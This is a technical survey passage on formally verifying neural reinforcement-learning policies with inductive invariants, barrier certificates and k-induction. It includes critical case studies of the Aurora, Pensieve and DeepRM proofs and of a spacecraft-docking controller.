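One way to find a preserved set is to fix its shape and solve for its size. *A Sums-of-Squares Extension of Policy Iterations* (2015) describes this method for general systems. (The "policy iterations" in the title are unrelated to reinforcement learning.) Each *template* is a fixed function p, and the unknown is a bound w(p). The set of states x with p(x) ≤ w(p) for every template p is an inductive invariant if it contains the initial states and the system maps it into itself.

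A simple example is the system x′ = x/2 + u, where the disturbance u is at most 0.4 in either direction. The templates x and −x with the same bound w give the set −w ≤ x ≤ w. The largest possible next value is w/2 + 0.4, so the set maps into itself if w/2 + 0.4 ≤ w, or w ≥ 0.8. Any w from 0.8 to 1 proves that x stays between −1 and 1. Computing the reachable states step by step would never finish, because the bounds 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and so on approach 0.8 without reaching it.

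In two or more dimensions, the choice of directions matters. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines *template polyhedra*, which are sets with flat sides in a fixed list of directions. Examples include rectangles and octagons, which in two dimensions limit p, q, p + q and p − q. Neither shape is enough for the coasting craft of the previous section, whose state holds its last two positions p and q. Any octagon that contains the craft's run also contains the state (0.4, 0.8), so it must contain the successor (0.8, 1.0). It then also contains (0.6, 1.0), which leads to position 1.2, beyond the limit of 1. The list must include the direction 2q − p, which the hand proof relied on.

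When a neural policy controls the system, finding the largest next value in each direction means solving an optimisation problem over the network. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker were the first, in 2021, to verify that a neural policy keeps a system within a safe region for unbounded time. They used optimisation to compute template polyhedra that over-approximate the reachable states. Their method gives the same kind of guarantee as k-induction without unrolling the system, but it requires a set of directions that can define a preserved set containing all the reachable states and none of the bad ones.

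*Predicate abstraction* uses true-or-false statements instead of directions. The tool groups states by which statements are true of them, and allows a move from one group to another if the policy can take some state in the first to some state in the second. The groups reachable from the initial ones together form a preserved set. For the doubling system, the statements x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1 give three groups, and the group x ≤ 0 leads only to itself, which proves the property.

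*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes how Vinzent and colleagues applied this to neural policies in 2022. They tested it on planning problems with non-deterministic actions and added conditions for what counts as unsafe. Their method did better than predicate abstraction that ignores the policy, and handled more cases than bounded model checking or listing the states one by one. The review's main criticism is that a person has to supply the statements. It also notes that most of the optimisations work only for ReLU networks.

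Another option is to replace the network. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds a short program to imitate a learned policy and searches for a polynomial inequality that the program preserves. In its oscillator example, the first program and its invariant did not cover the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2, so the tool added a second program, whose action is 0.88x − 2.34y, with an invariant of degree four. Neither program is safe from every starting state, but the two invariants together cover the starting region, and their union is an invariant of the combined program. The search may never end, although it did well in the experiments. Because the proof is about the program, it covers the deployed system only if the program makes the decisions or can override the network.

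Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, dealt with a closely related problem. A recurrent network has a memory that it updates with each input, so checking it over many inputs also leads to unrolling. They infer invariants that turn the recurrent problem into non-recurrent ones. For example, let the memory be m′ = ReLU(m/2 + x), with m starting at 0 and x between 0 and 1. If m ≤ 2 before a step, then m ≤ 2 after it, because 2/2 + 1 = 2. The network's output after any number of steps can then be checked with one copy of the network, with m as an extra input between 0 and 2. Their proof-of-concept tool outperformed the best earlier methods by orders of magnitude. A policy with such a memory would need the same treatment, since its memory is part of the state.

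Hardware verifiers often build J from the step counterexamples, using an algorithm called IC3 or property-directed reachability. It takes a state that leads to a violation, looks for a larger group of similar states that the system cannot enter, and excludes the whole group. None of the work on neural policies discussed here uses it. When states are real-valued, the group is hard to choose well. In the doubling system, for example, the algorithm has to exclude every state above 0 in response to a counterexample from 0.75.

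### Barrier certificates

A preserved set can also be defined by a single function. Li and colleagues show how to check one for a neural policy with α,β-CROWN. Let g(x) be the next state under the policy and V a function that is never negative. The candidate set contains the states in a box whose V is below some level ρ. The solver checks that every x in the box meets one of these conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the set;
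- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for a fixed κ between 0 and 1, and g(x) is still in the box.

A state in the set therefore has a successor with a smaller V, which is in the set too. Without the first option, V would have to fall everywhere in the box, and Li and colleagues warn that this is likely to fail even when V is a valid certificate. They also allow disturbances. If a disturbance can add at most ν to V in a step, successors still stay in the set if ν ≤ κρ. For x′ = x/2 + u, taking V = |x|, κ = ½ and ν = 0.4 gives ρ ≥ 0.8, the same bound as before.

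A *barrier certificate* is a function B that is at most 0 on every initial state, is above 0 on every unsafe state, and never increases from one state to the next. The states with B(x) ≤ 0 therefore form an inductive invariant that meets all three requirements. Li and colleagues use the opposite sign in their continuous-time version, where h(x) ≥ 0 marks the safe states. For some fixed α > 0, h may decrease no faster than αh(x) per unit of time, so the allowed rate of decrease approaches zero near the boundary.

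Older methods searched for B among polynomials. More recent ones train a neural network to be B, in a loop known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The learner trains B on sampled states, a solver checks the conditions over the whole state space, and any counterexample goes back into the training data. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) calls the result a neural proof. Training can produce a bad candidate, but this doesn't make the proof unsound, because the proof depends only on the solver's check. Abate prefers certificates to methods that divide the state space into finitely many cells, because the number of cells tends to grow very quickly with the size of the system.

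How B is trained affects how hard the check is. Li and colleagues recommend building the solver's bounds into the training objective. On a two-dimensional quadrotor task, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

### k-inductive barrier certificates

The rule that B never increases is strict. Anand and colleagues relaxed it in 2021 by bringing in k-induction, so that B may rise for a while as long as it has come back down after k steps. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, train neural networks to be such functions. With f(x) as the next state and fᵏ(x) as the state after k steps, their conditions for some ε > 0 are:

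- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state;
- B(x) > (k − 1)ε for every unsafe state;
- B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) + ε wherever B(x) ≤ (k − 1)ε;
- B(fᵏ(x)) ≤ B(x) wherever B(x) ≤ 0.

B is at most 0 at the start of a run, and the last condition ensures that it is at most 0 again after k steps, 2k steps and so on. Between those points, B can rise at most k − 1 times, by at most ε each time, so it never exceeds (k − 1)ε and the run never reaches an unsafe state. When k = 1, these are the ordinary conditions. Anand and colleagues required the last two conditions in every state, while Wooding and colleagues require them only where they matter.

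An example shows what the relaxation gains. Let a system move from (x, y) to (2y, x/4). Runs start where |x| + |y| ≤ 1, and states with |x| + |y| > 2 are unsafe. The natural candidate B = |x| + |y| − 1 is not an ordinary barrier certificate, because the step from (0, 1) to (2, 0) raises it from 0 to 1. But two steps halve both numbers, and from a state with B ≤ 0 a single step raises B by at most 1. B is therefore a valid certificate for k = 2 and ε = 1. (For k = 2, it is enough to check the one-step condition where B ≤ 0.)

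The system still has an ordinary certificate, |x| + 2|y| − 2, which never increases, is at most 0 on the starting region and is positive on the unsafe states. In general, the states with B ≤ 0, together with the states reached from them in the next k − 1 steps, form an ordinary preserved set. A larger k allows a simpler B, just as it allows a simpler property in k-induction.

Wooding and colleagues tested the method on three systems with two state variables each. They assume the dynamics are unknown except for a list of terms that may appear in them, and they recover the coefficients from a single noise-free run of five to seven states.

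| System | k | ε | Hidden neurons in B | Solver | Candidates until one passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | Z3 | 7 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.1 | 32 | dReal | 8 in the text, 2 in a figure caption |
| "Highly nonlinear" | 2 | 0.1 | 4 | dReal | 2 |

For each system they checked whether the finished B also met the ordinary conditions, and the solver found a counterexample every time. They conclude that their method finds certificates where ordinary ones fail. The test doesn't support this, because it rules out only the one function they had trained for the relaxed conditions. In the example above, |x| + |y| − 1 fails the same test although an ordinary certificate exists. For a fair comparison, they would need to train a new B for k = 1 with the same effort. They say that k-inductive certificates needed fewer rounds than ordinary ones across various simulations, but they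 give no numbers.

The proof for the "highly nonlinear" example also has a gap. It assumes that the state never leaves the square from −2 to 2 in both variables, but a direct calculation shows that the run from (1.5, −1), a corner of the starting region, leaves it at the eleventh step. The run then moves further from the unsafe region, so it is safe, but the certificate does not cover states outside the square.

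None of the three systems contains a learned policy. The neural network is the certificate, and the dynamics are given by formulas. If the system had a learned policy, f would include one copy of it and fᵏ would include k copies, so the last condition would need about as much unrolling as k-induction itself. The query would also contain two copies of B and k steps of the environment's dynamics, which a solver limited to piecewise-linear constraints could handle only in special cases.

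## What was proved for Aurora and Pensieve, and a later check that disagreed

Amir and colleagues report three proofs by k-induction, two for Aurora and one for the video policy Pensieve. They ran all three on a desktop with six Intel i5-8500 cores at 3.00 GHz and 32 GB of memory. As in the previous sections, k counts the states in the query. They write the width of the latency ranges as ε, but say they prove the Aurora properties as whiRL 1.0 formulated them, so ε is 0.01.

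| System | Fixed conditions | Demand on the output | k | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, excellent conditions | Latency gradients from −ε to ε, latency ratios from 1 to 1 + ε, sending ratios equal to 1 | Positive again and again | 2 | A few seconds |
| Aurora, heavy loss | The same latency ranges, sending ratios of at least 2 | Negative again and again | 5 | About 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve, poor connection | Every download takes the same time, between 4 and 15 seconds | The highest resolution is never the most probable choice | 1 | About 20 minutes |

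All three properties apply when the measurements stay within fixed ranges across the whole window, and they restrict only the sign of the output or which output is largest. None of the proofs is about an outcome, such as losses going down or a video playing without pauses.

### What the Aurora proofs guarantee

The proof for excellent conditions uses two consecutive windows of ten intervals, which together cover 11 intervals. It shows that after any 11 excellent intervals in a row, at least one of the last two decisions raised the sending rate. The proof for heavy loss uses five consecutive windows, which cover 14 intervals. It shows that after any 14 lossy intervals in a row, at least one of the last five decisions lowered the rate.

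If a single interval falls outside the ranges, the count starts again. For example, a link might lose 60 per cent of its packets (a sending ratio of 2.5) except in every tenth interval, when it loses 47 per cent (a ratio of 1.9). Each window then contains one interval with a ratio below 2, so the proof never applies to this link.

The proofs also don't limit the size of a rate change. Suppose that under heavy loss Aurora outputs 1 four times, then −0.001, and keeps repeating this pattern. The property holds because a negative output keeps coming back. But each output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5 per cent and the cut is negligible, so the rate grows by about 10 per cent every five intervals and by a factor of 2.7 in 50. A sender could satisfy the proved property while flooding a link that already drops most of its traffic. Ruling this out would require bounding the combined rate change over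 five consecutive intervals, which the published query does not do.

The 4.5 hours cover only the k = 5 query. whiRL 1.0's loop searches for the same requirement timed out at k = 9. They ran on a single thread of an older 2.50 GHz processor, so the times are not directly comparable.

### Pensieve's proof has no transitions

Pensieve's network has 25 inputs, and in each query Amir and colleagues fix all but one of them:

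- The previous chunk had the second-lowest of the six resolutions, going by their numbering from 0.
- The viewer has 4 seconds of unwatched video left, which is one chunk.
- The last eight downloads all took the same time.
- The eight throughput figures follow from the download times.
- The six options for the next chunk are constants.

The only free input is the number of chunks left to download, scaled between 0 and 1. The download time ranges from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, which gives 111 values. If each value had its own query, the 20 minutes would average about 11 seconds per query. Each chunk holds 4 seconds of video, so it takes at least as long to download as to watch, and the buffer cannot grow.

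With k = 1, the query contains only one state and no transitions, so the solver looks for a bad state among the inputs that meet the constraints. Even ordinary induction needs k = 2 in whiRL's count, so the k = 1 case is a normal verification query on one copy of the network.

The result holds at any point in a video of any length, because the policy's choice depends only on its current input. But it covers very few inputs. Eight downloads almost never take exactly the same time, and none of the 111 queries covers a history with seven downloads of 6.0 seconds and one of 6.1 seconds. Nor do they cover a history with eight downloads of 6.05 seconds.

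The encoded condition on the output is also weaker than the stated requirement that Pensieve should lower the resolution when the connection is poor. It only requires some other resolution to be more probable than the highest one, so a policy that jumped from the second-lowest resolution to the second-highest would pass.

### A broader result without induction

Amir and colleagues did not use induction for DeepRM, a learned scheduler that assigns a cluster's processors and memory to waiting jobs. They also sent the solver a single copy of the network, but with much wider input ranges. The 20 inputs describing how busy the cluster is could take any value between 0 and 1. With five identical jobs in the queue, the solver proved within seconds that the network always gives starting job 2 a higher probability than waiting.

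The scheduler should wait when the cluster is full. whiRL 1.0 had found individual cases in which it doesn't, and the new proof shows that it never waits when the cluster is full and the queue holds identical jobs. Amir and colleagues conclude that training biased the policy towards one position in the queue. A one-copy proof can therefore reveal a lot when the inputs are free to vary, so Pensieve's result is limited more by its narrow constraints than by its use of one copy.

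### Reinfier's different answer

Yang and colleagues checked the four Aurora requirements from the whiRL papers with their own tool, Reinfier, and set their results beside whiRL's:

| Requirement | Range of sending ratios in Reinfier | whiRL's result | Reinfier's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under excellent conditions, eventually change the rate | 1 | Proven | Proven |
| Under excellent conditions, eventually raise the rate | 1 | Falsified | Falsified |
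| Under heavy loss, lower the rate at once | 2 to 100 | Falsified | Falsified |
| Under heavy loss, eventually lower the rate | 2 to 100 | Proven | Falsified |

The tools give different results for "eventually lower", the property on which whiRL 2.0 spent 4.5 hours. Yang and colleagues report that they told the whiRL team, who confirmed a mistake in their papers, but this is the only account of the confirmation. Yang and colleagues attribute the error to an incorrect encoding of the property and do not say which constraint was wrong. They also cite the error as an argument for DRLP, the short constraint language they designed for Reinfier.

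The upper limit of 100 cannot explain the disagreement. whiRL 2.0 sets no upper limit, so any violation with ratios between 2 and 100 is also a violation of its property. Both tools use the same latency ranges and shift the history by one observation with each new state.

Reinfier's searches also show how badly the policy can fail in a single step. Under heavy loss, its output always stays below 86, but it can reach the next smaller bound that Yang and colleagues tried. An output of 85 would more than triple the sending rate while at least half of the packets go unacknowledged.

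### The length of the counterexample

Reinfier's liveness formula forbids repeated states, so "falsified" means only that the tool found a finite chain of different bad states. whiRL 2.0's proof allows up to four bad states in a row, so both answers can be correct if Reinfier's chain has four or fewer. A chain of five or more would satisfy whiRL's query at k = 5, and whiRL's UNSAT answer would be wrong. Yang and colleagues' table gives the ranges and verdicts, but not the length of the chain.

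According to their description of the algorithm, Reinfier starts its bounded check at depth 1 and increases the depth from there. At depth 1, "eventually lower" and "lower at once" produce the same query, because a single bad state violates both. "Lower at once" is known to be false, so if this reading is right, Reinfier would report "eventually lower" as falsified at depth 1.

A second set of results supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues raised the lower limit on the sending ratio until each property held. "Lower at once" holds for ratios from 50.11 to 100, and "eventually lower" holds from the same threshold, even though Yang and colleagues comment that "lower at once", the safety version, is stricter.

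A small policy shows why a difference would be expected. Let the state be two sending ratios, an older one a and a newer one b, both between L and 100, and let the output be

a − 2b.

This sender slows down unless the older ratio is at least twice the newer one. A single bad state needs 100 ≥ 2L, so "lower at once" holds when L is above 50. Two bad states in a row need two halvings, or 100 ≥ 4L, so they are possible only if L is at most 25, and three in a row only if L is at most 12.5. With L = 2, at most five halvings fit between 100 and 2, so the query is UNSAT at k = 6 and "eventually lower" is true. But a tool that stops at depth 1 would report "eventually lower" as falsified and give a threshold of 50 for both properties.

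Equal thresholds do not prove that Reinfier stopped at depth 1. For example, suppose a policy has a window of ten ratios and outputs the oldest minus twice the newest. Nine ratios of 100 followed by nine of 50 then produce nine bad states in a row. The threshold is 50 at every depth from 1 to 9, and a chain of nine bad states would contradict whiRL's proof.

The evidence for an error in whiRL's encoding is therefore mainly the confirmation that Yang and colleagues report. If their report is accurate, that confirmation outweighs this reading of whiRL's formulas, since whiRL's developers know their own code. In that case, the proof at k = 5 should not count as established. The property could still be true, because neither an invalid proof nor the published Reinfier result shows that it is false. A rerun that reported the length of the chain would settle much of this.

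### A factor of about two

Reinfier's threshold also resembles the factor of 2 that Amir and colleagues saw in some of their retrained copies of Aurora, which failed only if one sending ratio was at least twice another. In Reinfier's result, the property holds on the range from 50.11 to 100, where the top is 1.996 times the bottom, and fails once the range is slightly wider.

A ReLU network might behave like this because large sending ratios dominate its weighted sums, so the constants and the tiny latency figures hardly matter. Doubling all ten ratios then roughly doubles the output and leaves its sign unchanged, so whether the sender slows down depends on the proportions between the ratios rather than on their size.

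The match suggests where to look for a real violation, though it does not show that both groups studied the same network, since the factor of 2 appeared only in some copies. Steady losses cannot cause a failure of this kind, so a violation that lasts forever needs losses that keep changing. Under a cap of 100 the ratios cannot keep growing, so they would have to swing up and down. A search for histories that repeat every few intervals would test for such a violation directly.

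### Two verdicts on "eventually raise"

For excellent conditions, Amir and colleagues report a proof at k = 2 that "eventually raise" is true. But whiRL 1.0 had found a violation of the same requirement, also at k = 2, and Yang and colleagues list the requirement as false according to both tools.

These results cannot both be right for the same network. A loop at k = 2 is a state followed by itself, so whiRL 1.0's violation is a constant history on which the output is 0 or less. Repeating this state gives two bad states in a row, which satisfies whiRL 2.0's query at k = 2, so the solver should have returned SAT.

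whiRL 1.0's other results lead to a stronger conclusion. Eliyahu and colleagues found no violation of "eventually change" at k = 2, so no constant history within the ranges gives an output of exactly 0. The constant histories form a rectangle, with the latency gradient along one side and the latency ratio along the other, and the output varies continuously across it. A continuous function that is never 0 on a rectangle has the same sign everywhere. Since the output is negative for one constant history, it is negative for all of them. The network in whiRL 1.0 therefore cuts its rate whenever excellent conditions stay exactly the same, even on a perfect link where every gradient is 0 and every ratio is 1.

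Different latency ranges cannot explain the contradiction, because this perfect history lies within the ranges for any ε. A different transition relation is also an unlikely explanation, because to exclude the perfect history, whiRL 2.0 would have to assume that a link without loss or delay cannot stay that way when the sender slows down. This leaves two main explanations.

*The proof at k = 2 may be about a different property, "eventually change".* Amir and colleagues say their two proofs cover the liveness properties that whiRL 1.0 could not settle. Those were "eventually change" and "eventually lower", since whiRL 1.0 had already refuted "eventually raise". Yang and colleagues also credit whiRL with a proof of "eventually change", which whiRL 1.0 had only checked up to k = 10. However, the main text and the appendix of the whiRL 2.0 paper both require a positive output. The appendix also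 refers readers to the whiRL 1.0 paper for the violated properties, which include "eventually raise".

*The network may be different.* Both papers give a total of 48 hidden neurons, but networks of the same size can have different weights, and retrained copies of Aurora can behave differently. The output for a perfect link may be negative in one network and positive in another.

Amir and colleagues' conference slides do not help decide between the two. They list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" as separate properties, and no k in the list is larger than 2, although the paper's proof for heavy loss uses k = 5.

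The published papers do not resolve the question, but the whiRL 2.0 code and experiments are public, and a first test does not need a solver. One can give the network from the k = 2 experiment a history in which every latency gradient is 0 and every ratio is 1. If the output is 0 or less, "eventually raise" is false for that network and the proof must be about something else. If the output is positive and the whiRL 1.0 results are correct, the network is not the one in which whiRL 1.0 found its violation.

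### Why a second solver does not catch a wrong query

An UNSAT answer shows only that the constraints given to the solver have no solution. If those constraints don't match what the engineer intended, the solver cannot detect the mismatch. Yang and colleagues point out that Reinfier can compare the results of several network verifiers, which reduces the risk of an error. The comparison can expose a bug in one verifier but not a mistake in the query they all receive, because they will all correctly return the same irrelevant answer.

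A small mistake in the links between network copies can produce a false UNSAT. Aurora's inputs are in the order latency gradient, latency ratio, sending ratio, repeated for each interval. To shift the history by one observation, a script must move every value by three places. If it moves them by one place instead, the latency ratio in one copy, which is at least 1, has to equal the latency gradient in the next copy, which is at most 0.01. No input can satisfy this, so the solver returns UNSAT at k = 2 for any network. This particular mistake can't explain whiRL's heavy-loss result, because whiRL would then have stopped at k = 2 and never reached k = 5.

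Published constraints can contain similar errors. In one search, Yang and colleagues look for the lowest latency ratio above which Aurora always slows down under heavy loss, and they report a threshold of 98.07. The printed constraint limits the latency ratio to between the value under test and 1.01. No ratio can satisfy this if the value under test is above 1.01, so the property would hold trivially at values far below 98.07. The actual query probably used a larger upper limit, and the error is likely only in the table.

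Two quick checks catch some of these mistakes. The engineer can delete the condition on the outputs and rerun the query, which should then return SAT with an ordinary history. If it still returns UNSAT, the remaining constraints contradict each other. The engineer can also run a query whose answer is known. For example, Aurora violates "lower at once", so the liveness query for heavy loss must be SAT at k = 1. This query tests the input ranges and the sign of the output condition, but not the links between copies, which first appear at k = 2. To test the links, the engineer can simulate a connection for k + 9 intervals, set the inputs of all k copies to the recorded values, and check that the solver returns SAT without the output condition.

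## Spacecraft docking: retraining a policy until the step succeeds

Mandal and colleagues changed the policy when verification failed, whereas the whiRL work kept the policy fixed and increased k or changed the constraints. Their controller had to steer one spacecraft, the *deputy*, to another, the *chief*, in two dimensions. The first controller they checked failed in many regions at every k they tried. They then trained a smaller one with a different reward, and the solver returned UNSAT in every region.

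### A system with exact dynamics

The chief sits at the origin. The state has four numbers, the deputy's position (x, y) and its velocity (ẋ, ẏ), and the policy chooses a thrust between −1 and 1 newton in each direction. The deputy weighs 12 kg and moves according to the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, which describe how a craft drifts relative to another on a nearby orbit:

ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x + Fₓ/12

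ÿ = −2nẋ + F_y/12

Here n is 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit every 102 minutes. Full thrust accelerates the craft at 0.083 m/s². Within 25 metres of the chief, at speeds up to 0.2 m/s in each direction, the orbital terms contribute at most 0.0005 m/s², so the craft's velocity changes very slowly without thrust.

For a fixed time step, these equations have an exact solution in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the thrust. The transition relation T can therefore be exact, so each SAT answer is a trajectory that the model really produces. A sequence of any length has only four free inputs, compared with 42 in Aurora's query at k = 5. (The printed formula for the next ẋ has an error, since it does not return the old ẋ when the time step is 0.)

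The benchmark counts the deputy as docked when it is within 0.5 metres of the chief. Mandal and colleagues instead use a square with x and y both between −0.35 and 0.35, because a solver can handle its straight sides and it fits inside the circle of radius 0.5 metres. The liveness property is that every run eventually enters this square.

### Why distance alone fails

The usual way to prove that a run reaches a goal is to find a *ranking function*, a quantity that has a lower bound and falls by at least a fixed ε at every step until the run reaches the goal. With k-induction, it only has to fall by ε within every k steps. If it starts at 10, cannot go below 0 and falls by at least 0.1 within every five steps, the run reaches the goal within 500 steps.

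The obvious ranking function for docking is the distance to the chief. Mandal and colleagues use the *Manhattan distance*, |x| + |y|, because it is piecewise linear, whereas the Euclidean distance contains a square root.

The distance doesn't always fall, however. Suppose the deputy is 5 metres away and moving outwards at 0.2 m/s. Even at full thrust, it takes 2.4 seconds to stop and drifts another 0.24 metres in that time. It then needs another 2.4 seconds to return to 5 metres, so no policy can bring it closer than that in the first 4.8 seconds. A larger k would cover this delay if the policy always braked hard, but a learned policy may not.

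*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same task, reports that most counterexamples lay in a cone around one of the axes. There the craft is already close to the chief in one direction but not in the other, and needs an elaborate manoeuvre.

The k-induction study therefore uses a weaker property. Write D for the Manhattan distance and S for the L1 speed |ẋ| + |ẏ|. From any state, after k steps, at least one of these must hold:

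- D has fallen by more than ε;
- S has fallen by more than ε.

A craft that is moving away but braking now meets the property, because its speed is falling.

### The proof that the craft turns towards its goal

If the property holds in every state, then every run must move towards the chief at some step. Otherwise D would never decrease, so the first alternative would never hold and S would have to fall by more than ε every k steps. After more than S/ε such rounds, the speed would be negative, which is impossible.

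The solver searches for a state from which neither D nor S has fallen by more than ε after k steps. As in whiRL 2.0's liveness query, the first state is arbitrary and there is no base case.

An UNSAT answer at k = 3 does not imply one at k = 4, unlike in the earlier step queries, because this query compares only the first state with the last. The craft could be closer after three steps and back where it started after four. If the query also assumed that neither D nor S had fallen at any earlier step, UNSAT at k = 3 would imply UNSAT at k = 4, with no further copies of the network. The property would then be that D or S falls *within* k steps, which is enough for the proof.

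### The first controller

The benchmark's original network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Queries on it took a long time.

Mandal and colleagues publish one counterexample, in which the spacecraft starts almost at rest at x = 0.53 and y = 0.51, about 0.7 metres from the chief. It moves steadily away from the chief and turns back only after many steps. This is an ordinary start, because runs in this benchmark begin at rest. The craft does come back, so the detour is consistent with docking and refutes only the claim that distance or speed falls within a few steps.

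In principle a larger k would cover the detour. But each copy of this network has 512 neurons, so twelve copies have 6,144.

### Changing the policy to suit the proof

*Design for verification* means choosing the architecture and the training of a system so that a proof becomes easier. Mandal and colleagues made four changes:

- **Smaller network.** Two hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons replaced the two layers of 256 tanh neurons. Twelve copies now have 480 neurons, as many as ten copies of Aurora.
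- **Fewer observations.** The original policy also received its own speed and the speed limit at its current distance. Both are nonlinear functions of the state, and Mandal and colleagues thought that the speed limit might be causing irregular trajectories. The new policy sees only the four state variables.
- **A reward in the same units as the proof.** The reward for getting closer now uses the Manhattan distance.
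- **Easier training conditions.** Runs start within 5 metres of the chief instead of 150, and the craft has to come within 0.25 metres instead of 0.5.

The distance reward at each step is f(D now) − f(D before), with

f(D) = 2·2^(−D/5) + 2·2^(−D/0.5).

The second term is new and concerns the last metre. Moving from D = 1 to D = 0.35 earns 0.16 from the first term alone and 0.90 from both, which gives the policy a much stronger incentive to finish the approach. Over a whole run, the distance rewards add up to f(D at the end) − f(D at the start), whatever happens in between. A detour therefore lowers the policy's return only because it burns fuel, which the reward also penalises, and because training gives later rewards less weight.

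The retrained controller flies almost straight to the chief from the same start as the published counterexample. Mandal and colleagues made all four changes before reporting a successful proof, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. Shrinking the network would have made the queries easier to solve, but a small network that takes detours would still have failed them.

### Splitting the state space

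The check covers positions from −25 to 25 metres and velocities from −0.2 to 0.2 m/s along both axes. A single query over ranges this wide would be hard to solve, so Mandal and colleagues divided the positions into 25 square tiles, each 10 metres wide, and posed a separate query for each.

For each tile, the algorithm tries k from 1 to 20 in order, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per query, and stops at the first UNSAT answer. Any tile that timed out was divided further, and the search started again on the pieces. This is sound because every state lies in some piece. The pieces can have different values of k, in which case the proof above uses the largest.

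They ended with 71 pieces, all UNSAT:

| | Minimum | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Time in seconds | 0.02 | 1.76 | 194 | 4,296 |

The times add up to about 3.8 hours, almost a third of which was spent on the slowest piece. The total excludes the attempts that timed out before a tile was divided.

Tiles near the chief needed more splitting and more time than distant ones, some of which needed no splitting at all. If failures came mainly from states that training never visited, the distant tiles should have been harder, since the new policy trained from starts within 5 metres and the check extends to 25. A likely reason is that far from the chief the position dominates every weighted sum in the network, so most neurons keep one sign across a whole tile and the thrust points inwards. Close to the chief the policy has to brake, correct sideways drift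 and reverse, and many neurons switch within a small area.

Splitting works well here because there are only four inputs. Halving every range gives 16 pieces, against millions for Aurora.

Mandal and colleagues also simulated trajectories from random states in the region and found no violation of the property.

### What the 71 answers establish

The published bounds include the origin, where the property is false for every policy because a craft at rest there has D = 0 and S = 0, and neither can decrease. The queries must therefore have excluded some area around the chief. This is harmless if the area lies inside the docking square, but the published description does not specify the area.

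For any craft that starts at rest in the checked region, the result is stronger than the general proof. The craft's speed is already 0 and cannot fall, so D must fall by more than ε within 12 steps. This needs no assumption about where the craft goes next.

The property does not guarantee docking, as Mandal and colleagues acknowledge. A comet orbiting the sun also satisfies the property's "within k steps" form if k is large enough, because its distance to the sun falls on the way in and its speed falls on the way out, yet it never reaches the sun.

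The paper leaves the verification of a second required property to future work: whenever a step brings the craft closer, it is more than ε closer some steps later.

As written, the two properties together do not guarantee docking. Suppose a system alternates between two states, one with D = 5 and S = 0.3 and the other with D = 6 and S = 0.1. The speed falls when the system leaves the first state, and the distance falls by a full metre when it leaves the second. Both properties therefore hold with k = 1 and ε = 0.05, but the system never docks. The second property allows the craft to move away after each approach and lose the distance it gained.

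One way to close this gap is to require that the craft is also *still approaching* once it is ε closer. The property then applies again from that moment, so D falls by another ε, and this repeats until the craft enters the square. Checking the extra condition takes one more copy of the network.

Another option is a single ranking function that combines both quantities, such as D + 3S, with S in metres per second. When the craft brakes at full thrust from an outward speed of 0.2 m/s, D rises by at most 0.2 each second while 3S falls by 0.25, so the sum falls. When it sets off from rest at full thrust, the sum first rises, then drops below its starting value after about six seconds. A policy that thrusts hard enough might meet this condition at a k within the range Mandal and colleagues tried, but they do not report testing such a function.

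### Whether the craft stays in the region

The proof applies the property repeatedly along a run, but the solver has checked it only for states inside the box, so the proof does not cover a run once it leaves the box.

No policy can always keep the craft within 25 metres. A craft at x = 25 moving outwards at 0.2 m/s will be past that limit one second later, even at full reverse thrust. The craft can cross the velocity limits just as easily, since 2.4 seconds of full thrust take it from rest to 0.2 m/s.

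In the companion paper, Mandal and colleagues simulated controllers of several sizes, with the craft starting at rest within 10 metres in each direction. The two closest in size to the verified controller, with 16 and 32 neurons per layer, broke the benchmark's speed limit in 70 and 95 per cent of runs. That limit is 0.2 m/s plus a small allowance for distance, so the craft in those runs exceeded 0.2 m/s overall, though not necessarily in either direction alone. The verified controller was trained differently, so it may behave better.

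Part of the gap closes without any new query. The proof uses the property only once every k steps, and S is lower each time. If S is at most 0.2 at the start, it is at most 0.2 at all these steps, so both velocities are within the limits whenever the proof uses the property.

The craft could still drift past 25 metres before it turns round, and ruling this out would require a bound on the drift. A smaller starting area would leave room for the drift.

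### Two approaches that did not work

Before choosing the Manhattan distance, Mandal and colleagues tried polar coordinates, where the state contains the distance r itself. The property is then simply that r or its rate of change ṙ falls by more than ε. This property is also better because ṙ is signed, so if ṙ keeps falling, it must eventually become negative, meaning the craft is approaching.

Training a policy on polar inputs worked after some tuning of the learning rate and the order and scaling of the inputs, but the dynamics were the obstacle to verification. The researchers found no closed-form solution in polar coordinates, and converting the existing one introduced sines, cosines, square roots and an arctangent. They used a tool called OVERT to replace these with piecewise-linear bounds, but the result was too complex to verify. α,β-CROWN can bound functions such as the sine directly,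 so a solver of that kind might now get further.

The second attempt used *grid reachability*, the method described earlier that divides the region into cells and can produce spurious paths out of it. An arrow represents each possible move between cells. If the arrows form no cycle and none leads out of the grid, every run must end in the docking area.

The grid covered positions up to 10 metres and velocities up to 1.6 m/s, and each arrow represented one step. A binary search with Marabou set the cell sizes so that the craft could reach only neighbouring cells. An arrow from a cell to itself could be ignored if one velocity component kept its sign throughout the cell, because the craft would drift steadily in that direction and eventually leave. Cells in which a velocity component changed sign were limited to ±0.0002 m/s so that the craft would leave them at once.

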